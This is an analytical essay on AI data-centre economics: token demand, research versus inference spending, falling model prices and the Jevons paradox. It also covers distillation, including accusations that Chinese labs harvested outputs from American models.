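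Token counts also combine very different kinds of work. A token from a small model may take a hundredth of the computing of a token from a large one, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Most of an agent's input tokens come from a cache and need little new computing. If providers count cached tokens, a shift from chat to agents can multiply the token count while increasing the amount of computing much less.

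Some of the extra use also came from lower prices, since GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much at launch as GPT-4 had. To compare demand with Epoch AI's estimate of supply, one would need to know how fast demand would have grown if prices and model sizes had stayed the same, and nobody knows that.

### If every programmer were a heavy user

Epoch AI also estimated what would happen if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as much as the heaviest users do. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6, assuming 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day on the same assumption.

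There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI every day. That share of engineers would be about 14 million people. If they each used as much AI as Meta's employees do, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If they each spent Apple's maximum on Kimi, they would need about 4 billion a second.

The higher figure is hard to believe as an estimate of current demand. Fourteen million people spending $300 every working day would spend over $1 trillion a year, whereas Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion.

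Epoch AI concluded that the newest Nvidia racks would struggle to meet this demand if prompts were 128,000 tokens long, because they could then produce only 500 million output tokens a second. But the demand figures assume 25,000-token prompts, and at that length the same racks could produce 6 billion, enough even for the higher figure. If demand were also calculated with 128,000-token prompts, the Meta-based figure would fall to about 30 million and the Apple-based one to roughly 1 billion, because more of the tokens, or of the $300, would go on input. The racks would then fall short only if these programmers spent, on average, more than about half of Apple's maximum.

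### Reasoning, coding and the labs' own agents

The new demand comes largely from reasoning models and coding agents. On OpenRouter, reasoning models handled almost no tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by November. That count includes everything these models read and write, so the reasoning itself is a much smaller share. The average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mainly because of reasoning, though Epoch AI puts the recent average at 800.

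The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mostly because of programming. Prompts about code often exceed 20,000 tokens, while other prompts have hardly grown. Programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% to more than 50% during 2025. OpenRouter estimates these shares by classifying a 0.25% sample of prompts, from users who agreed to this in exchange for a discount. Since its customers are mostly developers, programming's share is probably smaller elsewhere.

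One person can now use more than $1 million of inference in a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer, Steinberger, who ran up that bill with 100 coding agents. Each agent cost about $13,000 for the month, or about $3,000 after optimisation. No subscription covers this much use, because providers set their prices for people typing questions into a chat window.

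The labs also use their own agents heavily. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch fitted a curve whose growth rate could change at certain dates, and the monthly doubling applies only to the latest period. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher used about $50 worth of tokens a day in April and $150 in June. Use then levelled off until late July, before rising to about $600 by the end of August. Willison guesses that researchers had got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

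These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are probably well above what the tokens cost it to produce. They are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. If 1,000 OpenAI researchers each used $600 worth every day, the annual total would be about $220 million, less than half a percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. But if this use doubled every month, the annual total would reach $50 billion in about eight months, so growth will have to slow soon. Before it slows, this use could still become a large part of OpenAI's inference.

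### Why research and inference spending tend to match

Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from $5 billion to around $8 billion, while its inference spending grew faster, from a little under $2 billion to about the same level.

The 2024 figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research. The inference figure also seems to leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the real shift was probably smaller.

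Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect spending on training and inference to stay fairly close. A lab can often get the same quality by training a model more or by using more compute on each task. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and could cut inference to a tenth by training ten times as much. It would then use 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101.

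More generally, suppose capability depends on $T^a i^b$, where $T$ is training compute and $i$ is inference compute per task. For $N$ tasks, the lab needs $T + Ni$ in total. If it raises $T$ by 1%, it can lower $i$ by about $a/b$ percent without losing quality. The extra training costs $0.01\,T$ and saves $0.01\,(a/b)\,Ni$ of inference. At the cheapest mix these are equal:

$$T = \frac{a}{b}\,Ni \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{Ni}{T} = \frac{b}{a}$$

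Inference should therefore use $b/a$ times as much compute as training in total, however many tasks there are. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, $a$ is twice $b$, and training should get two thirds of the total. One should get ten times as much compute as the other only if the trade-off is very lopsided. Epoch AI relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that most techniques cut training or inference compute about tenfold in exchange for increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. One such technique is to train a smaller model on more text than usual, so that each answer takes less compute. Another is to have a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

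This gives popular labs an advantage. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, a lab with 100 times as many tasks as another should use ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference per task. Its total compute is then only ten times as large, so it uses a tenth as much compute per task. These savings continue for as long as the lab can use more training to reduce inference per task, whereas the savings from batching run out once a rack is full.

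A lab can use more training to make answers cheaper only until its model is as small as it can be without losing quality. After that, more customers just mean more inference. The rule also fails if a lab badly misjudges demand, because it has to pay for training before it knows how many tasks there will be. And it doesn't apply to a company that serves somebody else's open-weight model, since that company may spend almost nothing on training.

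OpenAI's accounts are only a loose test of the rule because it is unclear what counts as training. In 2024 it spent about a third as much on inference as on all research and development compute, but nearly four times as much as on final training runs. The even split in 2025 fits the rule if experiments count as training. In that case, a lab that wins many new customers will also want more chips for research, so its total demand for compute will grow by more than its demand for inference.

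### Is there a shortage now?

Token totals alone suggest that there isn't one. The racks in Epoch AI's supply estimate could process about 64 billion tokens a second with very long prompts, counting input and output, and they make up only about 40% of the world's AI compute. Exponential View's lower estimate of world traffic is 5 billion, so the racks could handle about 13 times as much. If $g_D$ and $g_S$ are the yearly growth factors of demand and supply, that margin would last

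$$t = \frac{\ln(64/5)}{\ln(g_D/g_S)} \text{ years}$$

It would last about 2.4 years if demand grew tenfold and supply grew 3.4-fold. If demand grew 4.6-fold, as Google's API traffic did, it would last more than eight years.

Yet Anthropic has had to reduce customers' quotas at peak hours and encourage them to work at quieter times. One reason is that the supply estimate is generous, since it assumes every rack serves a mid-sized model around the clock. Another is that other companies own or lease most of the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 7% of those in operation, and research took about 60% of its compute spending. So perhaps 3% of the world's working AI compute was serving Anthropic's customers just before its revenue rose fivefold in five months. A lab with such a small share can run out of chips while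 the world has plenty, which helps to explain why Anthropic was willing to pay so much for capacity at short notice.

The quotas are weaker evidence than they look, though. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so extra use costs them nothing, and some would hit a limit even if chips were abundant. Peak-hour limits also suggest chips are less busy at other times. Google took two of its three Gemini models away from free users in October 2026, but gave no reason. It may have been saving chips or trying to sell subscriptions.

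Rental prices are more informative because customers pay for every hour. *Token Economics*, by the investment newsletter crackthemarket, puts the average for current-generation chips at $5.33 an hour, and at up to $8.50 for chips available on demand. If these are GB200s, $5.33 is about $2.10 for each H100-equivalent, close to the $2 an hour that Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's 2024 spending gives as typical for an H100. New chips do more work per watt, so one would normally expect the price of a unit of computing to fall. It has not fallen, which, along with the 30% rise in rental prices early in 2026, suggests that supply is tight.

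The average also works out at about $22 million per megawatt per year, well above the $10 million to $15 million that Dylan Patel considers typical. Short rentals cost more because the owner risks idle chips when the customer leaves, but some of the premium probably reflects scarcity.

Amazon has said that its capacity for 2027 is largely sold. Those sales reflect what its customers expect to need, and about half of the big cloud companies' unfilled orders come from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both labs have overestimated their growth, capacity that is sold out now could sit idle in 2027. Low vacancy rates in data-centre buildings also reflect expected use, since tenants sign leases long before they install chips and owe rent whether or not the chips are busy.

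### Would the demand last?

Even a real shortage today wouldn't prove that people will want all this capacity in five years. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, compares what users spend with what companies pay for chips. Users of generative AI spent about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia took in $81.6 billion for its chips and other chip designers about $15 billion. The chips will work for several years, so buyers don't expect one quarter's sales to pay for them, but they are counting on sales growing a lot. DeLong concludes that nobody knows whether customers already find AI useful or are paying to learn how to use later versions.

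In *token economy*, the blogger hanchenli makes a similar point by comparing tokens with the fibre-optic cable that companies laid in the late 1990s. People eventually needed the cable, but too late for many of the investors. Companies may be using so many tokens now because managers have set aside money for experiments, and they could cut those budgets quickly in a recession.

Low prices may also inflate demand. When a subscription costs less than the computing behind it, the provider pays the difference, and some customers would use less if they paid the full cost. Providers could therefore end the shortage without new data centres, by raising prices or tightening usage limits.

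Real spending has still grown very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. Epoch AI argues that how long this growth lasts depends partly on whether it comes from better models or from more people adopting existing ones. Adoption usually slows after a few years, as the likely customers sign up. Better models could keep demand growing if each improvement opens up new uses, as seems to have happened with coding agents.

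## Do cheaper models reduce the need for data centres?

Cheaper models have not reduced the need for data centres so far. The price of having AI do a given task falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, yet companies keep buying more chips because customers give models more and harder tasks. Lower prices probably explain only part of this, since much of the new demand seems to be for work that no model could do at any price a year or two earlier.

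### How fast prices fall

A lower price per token does not always make a model's answers cheaper. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens while it reasons, its answers cost twice as much. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which put the yearly fall in prices between nine- and 900-fold, was based on prices per token and so did not account for the extra tokens. Newer studies measure the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark.

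Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates over three years. On average, the price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

In January 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a drop of more than 700-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold, but prices fall fastest when a score is new. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year and the rate two years later at 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies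 can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. Then they fitted this equation:

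$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is time, so $\beta_2$ measures how quickly the price changes at a fixed score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% range includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

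These figures cover only models that offered a better deal than any earlier model. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold. Customers therefore get the full saving only if they switch to each new best-value model. Owners of closed models almost never cut the price of a model after releasing it, so customers who stay with one are unlikely to get a discount.

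The cost of real work may also fall more slowly than the cost of answering benchmark questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, checking and the person who signs off the result.

### Where the savings come from

Jean-Stanislas Denain describes the technical reasons models get cheaper in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Better training, often on a large model's answers, lets a small model do what only a large one could do before. Serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips, for instance by compressing the KV cache. Newer chips cost less per operation. Models also learn to reason more briefly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's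 tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

A company can also lower its price without technical progress, by accepting a thinner profit margin. To separate this from the other causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can serve, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. They treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, divided it by the fall in the cost of chips, and attributed what was left to better methods. The table applies the same reasoning to their estimates for the best bargains.

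| Cause | Yearly factor, science questions | Yearly factor, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods (models and software) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Extra fall when closed models are included | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Thinner margins are the most likely explanation for the third row, but that row's figure is the least certain in the table. The 90% range for open-weight science prices alone runs from 2.2 to 9.6. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, which cannot be determined from either study.

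The effect of a fall in AI prices on data centres depends more on its causes than on its size. Better methods reduce the number of operations a task takes. Cheaper chips reduce only the cost of each operation, and thinner margins lower the price without changing anything in the data centre. A 5.3-fold fall in price might therefore come with only a 3.2-fold fall in computing per task.

### When efficiency increases total computing

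Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it, which offsets part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If total use of the resource rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about coal in the nineteenth century.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose that customers run $N = AP^{-e}$ tasks at price $P$, where $A$ is a constant, and that each task takes $c$ units of compute. If both the price and the compute per task fall $k$-fold, total compute becomes

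$$\frac{c}{k} \cdot A\left(\frac{P}{k}\right)^{-e} = k^{\,e-1} \cdot cAP^{-e}$$

In other words, it changes by a factor of $k^{e-1}$. For a tenfold gain in efficiency this gives:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | halves |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | stays the same |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | doubles |

Fairly small differences in elasticity therefore decide whether the world needs half as many chips or twice as many.

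The formula assumes that price and compute per task fall at the same rate, but the breakdown above suggests that they don't. If the price falls $m$-fold and compute per task only $k$-fold, total compute changes by a factor of $m^e/k$. Compute therefore grows if the elasticity is above 0.7 for science questions ($m = 5.3$, $k = 3.2$) or above about 0.5 for mathematics. Some of the added compute would run on cheaper chips, so spending on chips would grow less than the number of operations.

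### Measured elasticities

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated price elasticities of demand from OpenRouter's records. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, so a simple comparison makes people look less sensitive to price than they are. The economists avoided this problem by using open-weight models that several companies serve. If one company charges less than another for the same model, the model's quality can't explain why that company gets more traffic.

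A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model gave 1.08, and a stricter version that also accounted for lasting differences between providers gave 1.11. At face value, 1.11 means that a tenfold gain in efficiency would increase total compute by about 29%.

However, the standard error is large, at 0.22, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. After a tenfold gain, total compute could therefore range from half to more than three times its original level.

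The estimate also includes switching between providers, whereas the formula requires the elasticity for the whole market. If one provider cuts its price and takes customers from another, its traffic rises even though nobody runs an extra task. OpenRouter's software often picks the provider and favours cheap ones, so a price cut shifts even more traffic. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the market-wide elasticity is well below their estimates, and they conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run.

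In the long run it still might. Their data capture daily changes in traffic, while a company may take a year to decide that AI is now cheap enough to build into a product. Nobody seems to have measured that slower response, which would be hard to do because the models also improve over a year.

### Demand for things that models could not do before

A price elasticity measures how much more of the same thing people buy when it gets cheaper, so it can't describe demand for something that wasn't on sale before. Until a model could reliably fix a bug across a large codebase, nobody could buy that service from a model at any price. When a new service like this becomes possible, people want more computing even if every existing price stays the same.

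If demand at unchanged prices grows by a factor $S$, total compute changes by a factor of $S \cdot k^{e-1}$. With a tenfold gain in efficiency ($k = 10$) and an elasticity of 0.7 ($e = 0.7$), compute would halve without new demand, but it grows if $S$ is greater than two. New tasks also tend to be larger than old ones (coding agents, for example, use long prompts), so relatively few of them can offset large savings on chat.

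OpenRouter's customers appear to have used most of the progress to get better models rather than lower prices. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, but the average price that customers paid per token barely changed in 2025. Input stayed close to $1 per million tokens, and output fluctuated between about $2 and $4. Over the year, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index. Anthropic, for example, charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users moved to the better model.

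The same records contain some evidence against the idea that each new model creates new demand. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it gained about as much traffic as Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost. OpenRouter's total traffic rarely jumped at a launch, with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 as the main exception. If new abilities raise demand, they probably do so over months, as developers build products around them. A 20-day window on either side of a launch would miss most of that increase.

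Not every use needs ever better models. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, but people who wanted translations were content with 0.32. Once translation is good enough, further progress mostly makes it cheaper, and unless people translate far more text, it will need fewer chips. The need for data centres therefore depends on whether demand for chips from uses like programming grows faster than demand from uses like translation shrinks.

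### What happened after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with a reported training cost of under $6 million. Investors reasoned that if a good model cost so little, the industry had ordered far too many chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

Robeco's *Economic AI*, a newsletter from an asset manager, describes the fear as one that cheaper technology would undermine the economics of American models. It adds that later research found DeepSeek's cost advantage to be "highly exaggerated". Robeco also points out that steep declines in cost are normal in technology. Transistors, solar modules and lithium-ion batteries all became over 99% cheaper in the space of 30 years. (At 13-fold a year, AI gets there in less than two.)

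Spending on data centres didn't fall. By Vanguard's count, hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 was more than three times what it had been in 2024. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected cheap models to shrink its market soon were wrong for at least the next two years.

The growth that followed R1 is weaker support for the Jevons paradox than it may seem. If R1 had set off a surge of extra demand, spending growth should have clearly accelerated, and the evidence that it did is mixed. There were other changes at the same time, most importantly the spread of coding agents, and companies had planned many of the sites before R1 was known outside China. The episode rules out a large, quick fall in demand for chips, but it doesn't show how much of the later growth came from lower prices.

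### Do the newest abilities always need more inference?

If new abilities keep demand growing, it matters whether they keep getting more expensive to run. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that they do. He was writing about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns through practice.

In an early reasoning model that Ord examined, this training helped a little by itself, but it helped much more by teaching the model to make good use of a chain of reasoning about 30 times as long. The extra training added perhaps 1% to the cost of making the model, but the longer reasoning made each use about 30 times as expensive. A lab has to pay for inference with every answer, whereas it can spread a training cost over all its customers.

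Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second trend is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. Labs could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that it already used as much compute as pre-training, and at that point another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by $(1 + 10)/2 = 5.5$. Ord concluded that labs would have to rely on longer and longer reasoning.

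Denain replied in February 2026, agreeing that new abilities often arrive with long, costly outputs but arguing that the cost then falls. Suppose the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so he didn't capture the later decline.

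Denain was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the charts had few points to fit a line to, and a better training algorithm can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

Ord's own evidence partly supports this reply. He notes that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to get the same scores on two benchmarks.

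One of Ord's premises is also out of date. He wrote that pre-training had stalled, which left inference as the only practical way to turn more compute into better results. But since February 2026, the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen seven times as fast as before. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicted that February that there would be "a bit of slowdown this year", but the capability scores of OpenAI's models have instead risen slightly faster than before.

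His point about cost at the frontier has held up better. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, while scores on the mathematics and software tests still improved more than 80% as fast. So the newest abilities have needed more inference in some fields and not much more in others.

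### Bigger tasks or more computing per task?

A rising bill can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs, as Greenblatt (2026) argues against Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent that does a day's programming uses more tokens than one that does ten minutes' worth, just as an engineer would charge more for the longer job. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

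In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart by METR to work out what each agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. At their most economical, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They were far more expensive near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that he had data on few models and that METR seemed to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, expensive model. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models doing more at the same low fraction of human cost.

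Both kinds of growth increase demand for data-centre capacity, but customers may not be equally willing to pay for them. A customer who gets a day's work for a small fraction of a day's wages will gladly pay for more tokens. If the cost per hour of work approaches a human wage, the customer may decide that last year's model is good enough.

### Yesterday's best and today's best

Together, the two trends imply a wide gap in cost between the best model and last year's best. If the cost of running the best model rises threefold a year and the price of any fixed capability falls fivefold, a customer content to stay a year behind pays about a fifteenth as much as one who insists on the best. At the top of both ranges, with an 18-fold rise and a tenfold fall, that customer pays a 180th as much.

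So far, many customers have wanted the best models or something close to them, and labs can charge more for these. *There's not enough AI*, an investor's blog post, reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. As long as people pay such prices, cheaper models that can do what older ones did mostly free up chips for more demanding work rather than make new data centres redundant.

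The same trends hurt a lab that stops improving its models. If the market price of its answers falls between five- and 13-fold a year, it has to sell five to 13 times as many each year to keep its revenue level. A new ability also stays scarce only briefly. At the initial rate that Roodman and Bye found, its price falls by about two thirds in the first three months and by almost nine tenths in six.

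## How far can distillation and open-weight models replace a large budget?

Labs with a few percent of OpenAI's research budget have stayed roughly four to seven months behind the best models, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. None of these labs has taken the lead, and staying close seems to have become harder since the autumn of 2026.

### Copying probabilities and copying text

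A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. After "the patient has a high", a teacher (the model that someone wants to copy) might give "fever" 60%, "temperature" 25% and "risk" 10%. A student model trained on all these probabilities learns which alternatives were nearly as good as "fever", which it could not learn from the finished sentence alone.

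Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015, and they meant the version with all the numbers. Their student minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(y, p_1) + \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_i q_{\tau,i} \log\frac{q_{\tau,i}}{p_{\tau,i}}$$

where $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. The first term is the usual penalty for missing the right answer $y$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when student and teacher agree exactly. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely options count for more, the factor $\tau^2$ keeps the two terms in balance as $\tau$ changes, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In a test on 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one 146. When the small one also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

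A competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic normally gets only text. It collects answers $y$ to prompts $x$ and trains the student to predict them token by token:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim q$$

With unlimited text, this training would aim for the same student as minimising only the divergence at a temperature of 1, because its average loss is that divergence plus a constant. But a token of text carries much less information than a full list of probabilities, so learning from text takes more data.

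A lab that owns the teacher model can use the richer method. Meta, for example, trained some Llama 4 models at the same time as a much larger teacher, so the small models saw as much data as the large one. Outsiders would find that very hard to copy. Distillation therefore also helps the leading labs, which use it to make cheap small models that compete with open-weight ones.

### What a student picks up

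The best-documented recent case is DeepSeek's own. In early 2025 the company had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens in all, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Anson Ho compares the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). (Ho classes this as distillation with full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text.)

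| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

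Even the smallest student can still do routine mathematics, but it loses most of its teacher's ability in science. Guessing alone gets 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, and the smallest student kept only about a fifth of its teacher's lead over that score. Facts about chemistry take up much more room in a model than a method of solving equations does. The two smallest models' mathematics scores in the table are probably higher than they would otherwise be, because DeepSeek started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

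The training itself cost little. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32B model needs about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and chip utilisation, that costs between $1,000 and $4,000.

Ho finds the evidence patchy on how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though other techniques contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seems to be several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute but not a tenfold one, and he would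 be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the model it learned from kept the same breadth.

### Why students rarely pass their teachers

Training on a teacher's text teaches the student to reproduce the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. The divergence term in the 2015 loss has the same effect. Only the penalty for missing the right answer pulls the student away from the teacher's errors. A lab that has only text can do somewhat better than plain copying by combining several teachers or by discarding wrong answers before training, for instance by keeping only code that passes its tests, but it needs reinforcement learning to go much further.

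DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning and distillation separately on the same 32B model. The model scored 47% on AIME with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% with distillation alone. Copying a strong teacher was therefore both better and cheaper for a model of that size. DeepSeek still concluded that going beyond the current limits would probably take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Ho agrees that followers will have to build their own practice environments and pay for the training.

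A lab can also use a stronger model to grade a weaker model's answers or create practice tasks for it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and other requests were meant to produce practice tasks. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts, and judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so the teacher's ability limits the student less directly than it does in imitation.

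### The accusations

In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even bigger campaign in June.

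If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, a figure Ho takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax would have collected over 100 billion tokens and Moonshot about 34 billion. Both totals are far larger than the 4 billion in DeepSeek's experiment, but tiny compared with pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which implies about 30 trillion tokens, so text from Claude could have made up only about 0.1% of the total. That text could have greatly improved the later stages of training, but Moonshot still had to pay for the rest of the training.

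Higher prices wouldn't stop distillation. Even at the $25 per million tokens Anthropic charges for Opus 5 output, 100 billion tokens cost $2.5 million, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year.

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) describes a debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is legal and common outside China too. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when labs apply it to their own models, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

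A second reply is that the accusations are true but probably don't explain much. Brookings (2026) argued in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation to fully explain its performance, and that China's talent and investment matter more than the accusers admit. That seems right, but distillation can be a small part of the total work and still make a large difference to the final result. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues similarly that Chinese labs have strong researchers and good base models of their own, and that distillation shortens the last and most expensive stretch to the frontier.

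There is little independent evidence. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it wants stricter limits on chip exports to China. It argues that much of the progress by Chinese labs comes from American models and is wrongly taken as proof that the limits don't work. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was again urging tighter controls in July.

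### Washington's response

Congress has mostly investigated so far. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report concluding that much of Chinese labs' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees recommend that companies share information about threats, that the government penalise illicit extraction, and that the United States build its own open-weight models. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) called for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still pending at the time.

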